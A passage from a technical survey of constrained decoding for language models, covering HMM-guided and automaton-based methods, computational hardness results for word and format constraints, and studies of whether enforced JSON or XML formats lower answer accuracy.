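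LTLA added 14% to the running time in a test on making GPT-2's text less toxic. A classifier can only estimate toxicity, so this was a soft preference, like the ones in *TRACE Back from the Future*, and the decoder didn't have to track an automaton. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much time LTLA adds with a hard constraint.

### Look-ahead with several particles

Even a good HMM differs from the language model, so HMM guidance alone doesn't reproduce the target distribution. P-GCD, which Dang and colleagues published in 2026, corrects for the difference with sequential Monte Carlo.

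P-GCD multiplies the HMM by the automaton to get a larger HMM, whose hidden states each combine one state of the original HMM with one edge of the automaton. The program applies the HMM's table and the automaton's table one after the other instead of building the full table for the product. With 1,024 hidden states and 1,000 edges, this takes about 500 times less work per step.

The decoder can use the product to help choose the next token, through a weighted geometric mean like GeLaTo's. It can also use the product to adjust each particle's weight according to its chance of satisfying the constraint later, which makes resampling less likely to drop a promising particle too early.

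All of P-GCD's outputs satisfied the constraint in the function-calling tests. The table shows its accuracy on function calls in JSON, with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Accuracy, 2 particles | Accuracy, 16 particles | Running time, unconstrained = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local mask | 68.2% | 69.7% | 1.08 |
| P-GCD, 1,024 hidden states | 68.6% | 71.5% | 3.11 |
| P-GCD, 16,384 hidden states | 69.2% | 71.6% | 10.2 |

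With 16 particles, the large HMM is hardly more accurate than the small one but takes more than three times as long. Sampling 2 million texts from the language model to prepare the HMMs took about two GPU hours, and fitting each HMM took another 0.2 to 3, depending on its size. A developer has to do this only once for each language model and type of text.

For formats like these, the budget-aware mask, which is almost as fast as a local mask, may be the better choice. On questions that the model had to translate into SQL database queries, the accuracies were:

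| Particles | Local mask | Budget-aware mask | P-GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

With a single particle, P-GCD did worse than either mask. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of resampling, which would normally correct the HMM's mistakes. With eight particles, it beat the budget-aware mask by only 0.1 points on a test of 500 questions. The benefit over local masking was larger on CommonGen, where the required words could go almost anywhere and the mask did little to guide the model.

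### Counting each text once

The SQL test used a nondeterministic automaton, which can accept the same text by several paths. P-GCD counts such a text once per path. For example, if a function call must include at least one matching pair of arguments, a call with two pairs is counted twice, so the HMM's estimate gives it too much weight. The zeros are still correct, because a text without an accepting path is never counted. Resampling corrects the excess weight only if there are enough particles.

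*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) solves this problem with a method called NFA-LM. Working backward from the length limit, NFA-LM samples valid endings and assigns each ending to only one of its paths. It then estimates the HMM's chance of success from the number of samples.

With their settings, the estimates for the prefixes of a given text are all within 10% of the HMM's exact values with a probability of at least 90%. In the 232 test cases where they could calculate the exact values, the largest error was about 0.3%. At worst, an unlucky set of samples leaves the decoder stuck. It can't produce an invalid text, because the program checks the last token against the automaton itself.

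They tested it on 500 constraints that are easy to write as nondeterministic automata but can require enormous deterministic ones. One type required at least one of several keywords to appear both before and after the word "and". GPT-5.6 Luna rated the quality of the valid outputs from 1 to 4. The results with Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model, were:

| Method | Valid outputs | Average time | Quality of valid outputs |
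|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar (mask) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied 61.2% of the constraints when it received them as instructions.

Ctrl-G ran out of time or memory on more than half of the constraints. Its higher average quality score more likely comes from leaving out the hardest cases than from its exact calculations, which is Sun and Meel's explanation, because errors as small as NFA-LM's could hardly make a visible difference.

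XGrammar's low score shows the "in the park" problem again. For one set of keywords, XGrammar and NFA-LM both started with "The actress uses an iron to curl her hair". NFA-LM continued with "for her role and uses the style in the film", which puts "uses" on both sides of "and". XGrammar finished the sentence without meeting the constraint, repeated the word "end" 46 times, and added "and uses" just before the length limit.

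NFA-LM's error bounds limit how far its estimates can be from the HMM's exact values, but not how far the HMM's values can be from the language model's, which may be the larger error.

### Can a decoder do without the HMM?

Automaton-guided beam search (ABS), the method from *TRIDENT*, also acts before the last possible moment, but it uses the distance to acceptance instead of a probability, so it needs no samples or training. However, distance doesn't reflect what reads well. "Dogs love" and "Dogs bark" are both one word away from satisfying the "snow" constraint, so ABS favors them equally. It relies on the beam to keep both, and then on the language model's probabilities to rank "Dogs love snow" above "Dogs bark snow".

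On CommonGen, this worked about as well as an HMM. Collura and colleagues report these scores on the validation set, with the same GPT-2 Large that hadn't been trained on keywords:

| | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G | 32.1 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 30.8 |
| ABS | 47.9 | 48.7 | 15.7 | 29.3 |

All four scores compare the output with human-written sentences, and both methods satisfied every constraint. The jump in BLEU-4 is hard to believe because CIDEr and SPICE both fell slightly. Collura and colleagues copied Ctrl-G's scores from its paper, so the two teams may have calculated BLEU differently.

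ABS was also faster. With a beam of 4, it took 0.74 seconds per sentence, compared with 3.49 for Ctrl-G. With a beam of 128, it took 9.45 seconds, compared with 12.01. ABS is therefore the easier method to try first when a developer needs a single good sentence. But it always returns the same sentence for the same request, so it can't replace HMM guidance when a developer needs varied samples that follow the target distribution.

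## Which constraints are too hard to guarantee efficiently?

NFA-LM and budget-aware masking both need an automaton small enough to store. Some constraints, even some that only list required and banned words, have no automaton that small. If a famous conjecture in computer science is true, no other method can guarantee these constraints quickly in every case either.

### Word constraints as logic puzzles

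Consider this constraint:

(snow or not dog or sled) and (not snow or not sled)

The text "snow dog" passes, and the text "dog" fails the first clause. Whether a text passes depends only on which of the three words it contains, so each word acts as a variable that is true if the text contains it. A text passes exactly when these values make the formula true. Any values that make the formula true also give a valid text, because a program can write out the true words with spaces between them.

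The same translation works for every formula in clause form, so asking whether any text meets a clause-form word constraint is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A polynomial-time method for finding solutions to SAT would also provide one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved. Trying every combination takes 8 attempts for three words and about 10^90 for 300.

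The argument doesn't involve a language model, so a better model can't remove the difficulty. Masking can't avoid it either, because an exact mask must remove every token that leads to a dead end. That requires determining, before the first token, whether any valid text exists. NeuroLogic Decoding stays fast by checking each clause separately. It therefore detects no conflict at the start in the constraint "(snow or ice) and not snow and not ice", since each clause could hold by itself, and it then searches for a text that can't exist.

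If P ≠ NP, no decoder can accept every clause-form constraint, answer correctly each time and always finish quickly. A developer has to accept very long running times in some cases, let the decoder sometimes decline to answer, or support a narrower set of constraints. GeLaTo, for example, takes the last option and doesn't accept bans.

These are worst cases, though. Programs called SAT solvers settle many formulas with thousands of variables in seconds, and most users' word lists are far simpler. A developer could run a solver before decoding starts. If it finds a solution that fits the token limit, the resulting word list could be the complete valid text that accepting-path decoding needs to begin.

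### Required words and a length limit

Without bans, a valid text always exists, because a list with one word from each clause passes. A token limit makes the question hard again. Suppose every word is one token and the constraint is:

(dog or sled) and (sled or snow) and (snow or husky) and (husky or dog)

Taking the first word of each clause gives "dog sled snow husky", but "sled husky" also satisfies all four clauses with only two tokens. Deciding whether n tokens are enough is the hitting set problem, where you are given several sets and must determine whether you can choose n items that include at least one from each set.

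This problem is NP-complete too, because it can express bans indirectly. In the first formula, let "sun" stand for the absence of snow, "cat" for the absence of a dog and "car" for the absence of a sled. Replacing each "not" gives

(snow or cat or sled) and (sun or car)

Then add a clause for each pair:

(snow or sun) and (dog or cat) and (sled or car)

If the text can have only three words, it must contain exactly one word from each pair, which again makes each variable either true or false. "Snow dog car" passes and corresponds to "snow dog" in the original puzzle. A six-word limit would make the puzzle trivial, because the text could include every word.

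Ordinary keyword lists are easier. On CommonGen, each clause lists the forms of a single concept, so the clauses normally share no words and each needs its own word. Phrases can still overlap, as "hot dog" and "dog sled" do in "hot dog sled". Finding the shortest text that contains every phrase in a list is also NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as SAT.

Adding a grammar can also make an easy word-list constraint hard to satisfy. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) describes a proof by Brew that arranging a given collection of words into a sentence that fits a context-free grammar is NP-complete. A program can quickly find some sentence that fits the grammar, or write down the words in some order, but finding an order that fits the grammar may take a very long time.

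### How large the automaton gets

Automaton-based decoders can need exponentially many states. If m words must appear in any order, the smallest deterministic automaton has 2^m states, just as constrained beam search needs 2^m beams. Suppose the text must contain "dog" and "snow". Adding "snow" satisfies the constraint if the text already contains "dog", but not if it contains only "snow" of the two words, so these two prefixes need different states. The same argument applies to any two different subsets of the m words, and there are 2^m subsets.

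| Required words | States, any order | States, fixed order | Size of one layer of Ctrl-G's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 MB |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 4 MB |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 134 MB |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 137 GB |

The last column assumes one-token words, an HMM with 32,768 hidden states, and four bytes per number. The decoder needs one such layer for each possible number of remaining tokens.

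CommonGen inputs have three to five concepts, so they need only 8 to 32 states. Perfect scores on that benchmark therefore don't show that a method could handle a product description that must mention 20 features.

Other constraints remain efficient to enforce even when the word list is long. A ban on a thousand one-token words needs only two states, because every banned word leads to the same dead state. Requiring 20 words in a fixed order takes 21 states, but rules out about 2.4 × 10^18 other orders.

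### Smaller automata and the problem of counting

Nondeterministic automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones for the same constraint. One of the constraints that Sun and Meel tested requires the token at a certain distance from the end to be a listed keyword. If it is the 20th token from the end, a nondeterministic automaton needs only 21 states, because it can start a new path at every keyword, count 19 more tokens and accept if the text ends there. A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each possible pattern of keywords and other tokens in the last 20 positions, which is about a million states.

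The savings can also be substantial for real formats. The character-level automaton for Dang and colleagues' SQL constraint had 7,999 states in nondeterministic form and 57,263 in deterministic form.

A nondeterministic automaton, like a deterministic one, needs at least 2^m states to check that a text contains every word on a list of m words. For each subset of the list, consider a valid text whose beginning contains only the listed words in that subset and whose ending contains only the rest. If the automaton accepted two of these texts by passing through the same state after their beginnings, it would also accept them with their endings swapped. At least one of the swapped texts would lack a required word, so each of the 2^m subsets needs a different state.

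Masking works just as well with the smaller automaton, but HMM guidance then counts some texts more than once, as P-GCD does. Sun and Meel note that exactly counting the accepted texts of a given length is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since the count shows whether there are any.

NFA-LM does approximate counting in polynomial time. Its theoretical running time grows with the cube of the number of automaton states and the inverse square of the permitted error. Sun and Meel also prove that, with high probability, NFA-LM and exact HMM guidance assign any set of texts probabilities that differ by at most the number of tokens times the permitted error.

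In their tests, with up to 64 tokens and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound is 6.4. The distance can never exceed 1, so this bound doesn't limit it. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would in theory take about 4,000 times as much computation. But the errors they measured were much smaller than permitted, at most 0.3%. If no error exceeded that, the distance would be at most about 0.2.

Polynomial time can still be far too slow. An approximate counting method also exists for context-free grammars, but its best known running time grows with the 57th power of the text's length, so doubling the length would multiply the running time by more than 10^17.

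### Finding a text, finding the best one and sampling

A budget-aware mask needs to find only one valid text. Finding the most probable valid text or sampling from the target distribution is harder, and can be intractable even when finding a valid text is trivial.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove this with an artificial model built around a SAT formula. The model first writes a random 0 or 1 for each variable. If these values make the formula true, it ends the text. Otherwise it adds one of two extra symbols at random and then ends. Five of the eight combinations satisfy the formula about snow, dogs and sleds, so the model can write these texts:

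| Text | Number of texts | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Values that satisfy the formula | 5 | 1/8 |
| Values that don't, plus an extra symbol | 6 | 1/16 |

The most probable text therefore contains a solution to the SAT problem whenever one exists, so a program that could always find that text could solve SAT. This makes finding the most probable text NP-hard even without a constraint. It stays NP-hard if the user specifies which tokens may appear at each position.

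The same model shows why sampling is hard. Suppose the text must have exactly four tokens, counting the end-of-text token. The acceptance rate Z is then 5/8, and multiplying it by 8 gives the number of solutions. Computing Z is therefore #P-hard, even though a tiny automaton can check the length. Choosing each next token from the target distribution requires similar sums over all possible continuations. Replacing the model's zero probabilities with sufficiently small positive ones wouldn't remove the difficulty, because rounding would still give the right count.

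Required endings raise the same problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of calculating the chance that a text ends in "love", which requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that do.

Collura and colleagues cite this hardness result to explain why SWYB searches only approximately for the most probable text. SWYB may therefore miss outputs that are more probable than the one it returns.

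These results apply to methods that must work for every efficient model. They don't prove that a particular trained model is hard to condition. Pachet and Roy also suggest that the results explain why language models often miss a required syllable count by one. But a mask can enforce an exact syllable count with a small automaton, so the hard part is finding the best line with that count or sampling such lines in the right proportions.

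The constraint itself can also be the source of the difficulty. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993; journal version 1996) studies restricted formulas, including those whose clauses have only two parts, such as (not price or currency), which requires a text that mentions a price to also mention a currency. A program can find a solution to such a formula in linear time, but counting the solutions is intractable, and for most of the restricted types even approximating the count is intractable. For a very simple model that includes each of m listed words independently with probability 1/2, the acceptance rate is the number of solutions divided by 2^m, so computing that rate is as hard as counting the solutions.

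When the model and the constraint are both simple, all three tasks are manageable. An n-gram model, for example, predicts each word from only the last few. A program can combine such a model with a small automaton to find the most probable valid text or sample exactly from the target. HMM guidance uses a similar combination, but the HMM only approximates the language model.

### A target that no efficient model can match

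If P ≠ NP, training a model to produce the target distribution directly can't always replace these calculations. Under that assumption, Kim and colleagues, who developed GUARD, prove that an efficient autoregressive model and a quickly checkable constraint can define a target distribution that no efficient autoregressive model can match. An efficient model here computes each next-token distribution in polynomial time.

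The proof uses texts that consist of a SAT formula, the symbol # and a value for each variable. Two of Kim and colleagues' examples use the formula from the start of this section, with x1, x2 and x3 in place of the words:

- `x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 1 1 0` is valid.
- `x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 0 1 0` is invalid, because the first clause is false.

The argument then has four steps:

1. The original model gives every text of this form a positive probability, whether or not the values are correct.
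2. The constraint checks the format and tests the values in the formula, which a program can do quickly.
3. The target distribution therefore contains only formulas with correct solutions. A formula that has no solution never appears in it.
4. Suppose an efficient model matched the target. Give it any formula followed by # and multiply its probabilities for those tokens. The product is positive if the formula has a solution and zero if it doesn't, so the model would solve SAT quickly, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

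The last step of the proof depends only on whether a probability is zero or positive, so no efficient model can even have the same set of possible texts as the target. An ordinary softmax model fails for a simpler reason: it never assigns a probability of zero. The proof also rules out using a quickly computed mask to add the right zeros.

Kim and colleagues based their theorem on *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021). Lin and colleagues show, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that more training can't solve the problem, because for some distributions the number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Even approximating the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

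*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the simpler example of texts that state the product of two large primes and then the primes. A program can easily write such texts by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. An autoregressive model has to write the product first and then factor it. If factoring is hard, the distribution of any efficient autoregressive model is at a distance of at least 0.99 from the correct one once the numbers are long enough.

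This example is hard because of the order in which the text is written. Lin and colleagues prove that autoregressive models can avoid the limit on possible texts if they write hidden text first and show only what follows. Here, the hidden text could contain the primes.

Rejection sampling can avoid the limit too, because it discards whole texts instead of committing to each token. Suppose the original model writes random formulas, with three different variables in each clause, followed by random values for the variables. Each clause holds with probability 7/8, so a text with ten clauses passes 26% of the time. Rejection sampling would need about four tries on average, and its output would follow the target distribution exactly. With 100 clauses, about one text in 630,000 would pass.

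### What remains possible for simple constraints

The theorem shows that some combinations of model and constraint are impossible to match, but not that everyday constraints are among them. Kim and colleagues point out that a required opening is solvable for any model, and that automaton constraints are solvable for n-gram models. For a neural model that must include or avoid a single word, they know of no exact method and doubt that one exists, but have no proof.

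Satisfying such a constraint is easy if the distribution doesn't matter. In their experiment with "amazing", Kim and colleagues also tried a sampler that forced the word in as the last token if it hadn't already appeared. Every text contained the word, but the target's divergence from this sampler was 6.06, compared with 0.633 for GUARD. The divergence from the original, unconstrained model is about 6.07, so forcing the word brought the distribution almost no closer to the target. The model still rarely wrote "amazing" without being forced to, so nearly all the texts just had the word added at the end.

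## Does constrained decoding make answers worse?

A decoder can always return valid JSON and still give wrong answers. Developers who use masks for function calls or data extraction usually care more about getting the right answer than about matching the target distribution. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether masking reduces accuracy.

### The 2024 study

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with several ways of getting structured output, including JSON mode, an API setting meant to produce valid JSON. The paper tested five models, with nine prompt wordings for each task. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN".

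| Model | GSM8K, free text | GSM8K, JSON mode | Last Letter, free text | Last Letter, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 29.9% | 56.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 47.8% | 65.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 65.4% | 70.1% | 7.6% |

Strict formats often improved accuracy on classification tasks, where the model picks from a list. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 diagnoses, JSON mode raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats can hurt reasoning but help classification.

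They also found a simple cause for some of the worst scores. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field. Suppose the question is to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. With the answer first, the output might be:

`{"answer": "27", "reasoning": "Dividing by 3 gives 2x - 1 = 27, so x = 14."}`

With the fields swapped:

`{"reasoning": "Dividing by 3 gives 2x - 1 = 27, so x = 14.", "answer": "14"}`

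The model writes from left to right, so reasoning can only help with what comes after it. Both outputs are valid JSON with the same two fields, but in the first, the model has to give a number before any reasoning. A schema that fixes the field order can prevent this mistake by putting the reasoning first, or force it by putting the number first.

### The replies

In November 2024 the company .txt, which sells constrained decoding, published a reply. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the free-text and JSON prompts were too different to compare. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving the schema. Kurt rewrote the prompts, added a worked example, put the reasoning first and ran Llama 3 8B again:

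| Task | Free text | Enforced JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

The 73% listed under "free text" for Last Letter comes from a prompt that asked for JSON without enforcing it. With the actual free-text prompt, the model scored 66%. The rerun shows that the drop to 7.6% was avoidable, but it is weak evidence that masks improve accuracy, because Last Letter has 150 questions and a difference of four percentage points is only six answers. Kurt's schema also required exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers as well as wrong formats.

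Tam and colleagues' data partly support the objection. In their tests, GPT-4o mini did better on all three reasoning tasks with an enforced schema than when it was only instructed to use a format (91.7% against 87.2% on GSM8K, for example). It still did better with free text than with the enforced schema on two of the three.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, a separate test of Google's models, also found mixed results. Structured output did about as well as free text when results for schemas in the prompt and schemas in the API configuration were combined. With the schema only in the configuration, accuracy on Shuffled Objects was 86.2%, compared with 97.2% for free text. A developer who enforces a schema should probably also include it in the prompt.

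### Unlikely tokens and unfamiliar splits

Bad field order and bad prompts are easy to fix. More worryingly, the mask itself may harm the model's reasoning by forcing it to continue from text it would rarely write otherwise.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that this is the main problem. They measure it by the allowed mass, the total probability of the tokens that the mask keeps. If a model gives nearly all its probability to starting with "Ok" and the mask forces `{`, the allowed mass is close to zero. Each such step moves the output further from the model's own distribution, and they call the total distance a "projection tax".

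But a large tax doesn't necessarily make the answer worse. When every valid text must start with `{`, forcing that token leaves the relative odds of the valid texts unchanged. Any harm must come from what the model generates after the forced tokens, and its size can only be determined by testing.

In their example, which uses the equation above, the model answered 27 under the mask and 14 after writing a free draft. The schema had only an answer field, so the masked model had no place to work through the problem, and it gave the result of the first step, 2x − 1 = 27. The example therefore fits the first explanation at least as well as theirs.

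The third possible cause is tokenization, since a mask can force an unusual split like the one that turned "Jean-Luc" into "Just-Luc" in Asadulaev's test. This is likely to happen on Last Letter. Models often write the letters with spaces between them, and each space belongs to the token of the letter after it, so a mask that bans spaces forces the model to use different tokens. None of the studies in this dispute measured how much this lowers accuracy.

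### Writing a free draft first

In March 2026 Reddy and colleagues proposed draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first answers in free text. The draft then goes into the prompt for a second run, in which a mask enforces the format. Because the reasoning is already finished, the second run mostly has to copy the result into the right fields, which a smaller model can do.

They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using XGrammar for the mask. An output counted only if it was both correct and valid. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems:

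| Model | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft first | MATH-500, mask only | MATH-500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.2% | 84.5% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

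With two further tasks, formulas for word problems and translation into formal logic, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. For the formulas, the grammar allowed only the final expression, so part of that gain again comes from letting the model reason.

The method was moderately slower than masking alone, taking 13% to 46% longer, depending on the model, on one H100 GPU with many requests in a batch. The gain didn't come only from the extra tokens. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the draft still helped, though less, with an increase from 28.6% to 32.2% for the 8B model and from 14.0% to 17.4% for the 1.5B model. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 73% with a majority vote over 13 masked answers and 78% with one draft.

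The second run almost never corrected a wrong draft. In the four models examined, only 73–84% of correct drafts led to a correct final output.

### Is the prompt or the mask to blame?

Reddy and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. On MATH-500, asking for JSON lowered the models' scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by another 9.4 to 27.6 points. They conclude that the mask causes most of the drop.

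A month later, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *The Format Tax*. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, with four formats. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask.

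The two studies overlap more than the averages suggest. For JSON on MATH-500, the case that Reddy and colleagues tested, Lee and colleagues found that the mask added about 4 points to the loss, and 11 for the smallest model, though both figures are still far below 27.6.

Scoring probably explains much of the rest. Reddy and colleagues' figures without the mask count a correct answer in any format. Their figures with the mask are identical to the strict scores in their main results, which count only valid output. The main results also include a strict score for prompting without a mask, apparently with the same kind of prompt:

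| Model | JSON requested, any format counts | JSON requested, only valid JSON counts | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so the mask barely lowers accuracy if the program that reads the output accepts only valid JSON. The loss comes from questions that the unmasked model answered correctly in broken JSON and that the masked model did not answer correctly in valid JSON.

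Some of those may be encoding errors. Answers in MATH-500 often contain LaTeX, which uses many backslashes, and JSON reserves the backslash for special characters. Inside a JSON string, `\sqrt` is illegal, and `\frac` turns into a control character followed by "rac". The model has to double every backslash, and if it gets this wrong under a mask, it can produce a valid string with a garbled answer. Lee and colleagues found that fixed rules for extracting answers missed correct ones wrapped in markup, so they had a language model judge the mathematics, which reduced the measured loss. But backslashes can't explain all of the loss, because the draft also helped on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers.

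A mask can also make answers worse by banning something the reasoning needs. Lee and colleagues' XML grammar excluded the characters `<` and `>` from the text, so a model could not write an inequality in the usual way. On MATH-500 in XML, the mask added 4 to 8 points to the loss for five of the six open models, and this ban may have contributed.

Newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a specific format, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that the same structured prompt can hurt weak models without affecting strong ones. One exception was GPT-5.4 nano, which handled enforced JSON well but lost 59 points of accuracy on MATH-500 with an enforced XML format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating.

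### Three kinds of constraint

In October 2026 Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published a larger comparison with eleven open models, ten of which solved tasks while the eleventh extracted answers. They sort constraints into three types:

- A format constraint fixes the structure, such as a JSON object with an answer field that can hold any string.
- A validity constraint also excludes answers that can't be right, for example by requiring four letters or an integer from 0 to 999.
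- A reasoning constraint restricts how the model reasons, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

They kept the prompt and expected format the same and switched the constraints on one at a time. In one setting the whole output was JSON, with a reasoning field before the answer. In another, called InWriting, the model reasoned freely and wrote only the answer in JSON. These are the results on Last Letter:

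| Model | All JSON, no mask | All JSON, format | All JSON, format and validity | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, format | Free reasoning, format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

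With matched prompts, the format mask never lowered a model's average score on this task. The large differences were between the two settings. With a mask in both, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% in JSON and 71.0% with free reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues therefore attribute most apparent losses from constrained decoding to comparisons between different prompts and output formats. Kurt's result supports this even more strongly. The same model scored 77% on Last Letter in enforced JSON with a prompt that included a worked example, whereas Nguyen and colleagues gave no example in their test.

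Validity constraints helped because models sometimes reasoned correctly and then miscopied the result. In one case, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". When the mask prevented it from stopping after three letters, it wrote "oyaa" instead. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B.

Such constraints may not always help. Reddy and colleagues found that requiring an integer instead of a string on GSM8K lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for a 1.5B model and 18.6 points for a 3B model. The second figure is doubtful because it is measured from 81.58%, which is the 7B model's score in their main results. Measured from the 3B model's score in those results, the drop would be about 10 points.

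Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. The fixed opening phrase raised Qwen3 1.7B's score on GSM8K from 75.8% to 77.7%, but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 62.2% to 55.6%.

The study's strict scoring favours masks. Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure, although many programs would accept it. They argue that the schema doesn't allow the code block. Gemma 2 9B's score of 0% without a mask therefore doesn't mean that it failed every puzzle.

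### What the proof assumes

Nguyen and colleagues also give a proof that a mask can't reduce accuracy. They hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and assume that exactly one token string is the correct answer and that the constraint allows it. At each step, masking divides the probability of an allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens. That total is never more than 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely. The proof is correct, but its assumptions exclude much of what is in dispute.

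The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it covers only the step from finished reasoning to the answer. It does not cover the case that worried Tam and colleagues, where the model reasons inside the format and the mask may change how it reasons.

The assumption of a single correct string matters too. Suppose the question is how many dogs pulled a sled, the answer is 12, and the mask allows only digits. With invented probabilities:

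| Answer | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| twelve | 0.60 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The probability of "12" rises, as the proof requires. But if "twelve" also counts as correct, accuracy falls from 70% to 25%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because "twelve" is a wrong answer under its assumptions.

Nguyen and colleagues found a milder version of this in one of their own experiments. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then masked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

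A different argument gives a more useful limit that also covers the reasoning. Under greedy decoding, if the model's unmasked output already fits the format, every token is both the model's most likely one and allowed, so an exact mask changes nothing. With the same prompt, a mask can therefore lower accuracy by at most the share of outputs that would have broken the format. For a model that follows the format 99% of the time, the limit is one percentage point. In Lee and colleagues' tests, only 55.7% of the unmasked outputs fitted the format, so a mask would have to change the other 44.3%.

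### Constraining only the answer

If answers get worse because the model has to reason inside a format, a decoder can leave the reasoning unconstrained. CRANE, which Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues published in 2025, alternates between free reasoning and masked output within a single text. As Lee and colleagues summarize its theoretical argument, a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The theorem supports giving the model tokens to reason with, but it doesn't apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field.

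InWriting works in a similar way. The model reasons until it would end the text, and the decoder then switches on the mask so that the model has to write the JSON answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens. The program reading the output has to skip the reasoning, so the method doesn't suit an API that requires JSON from the first character. Such an API can use the output of a second run, as in Reddy and colleagues' method.

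Lee and colleagues tested two ways of letting open models work freely before giving a structured answer. Answering freely and then reformatting in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Hidden reasoning before the structured answer improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11. On writing tasks, asking for LaTeX lowered the judged quality by about 5 to 16 points, even after the researchers removed the markup. A second call recovered much of that loss, but hidden reasoning did not.

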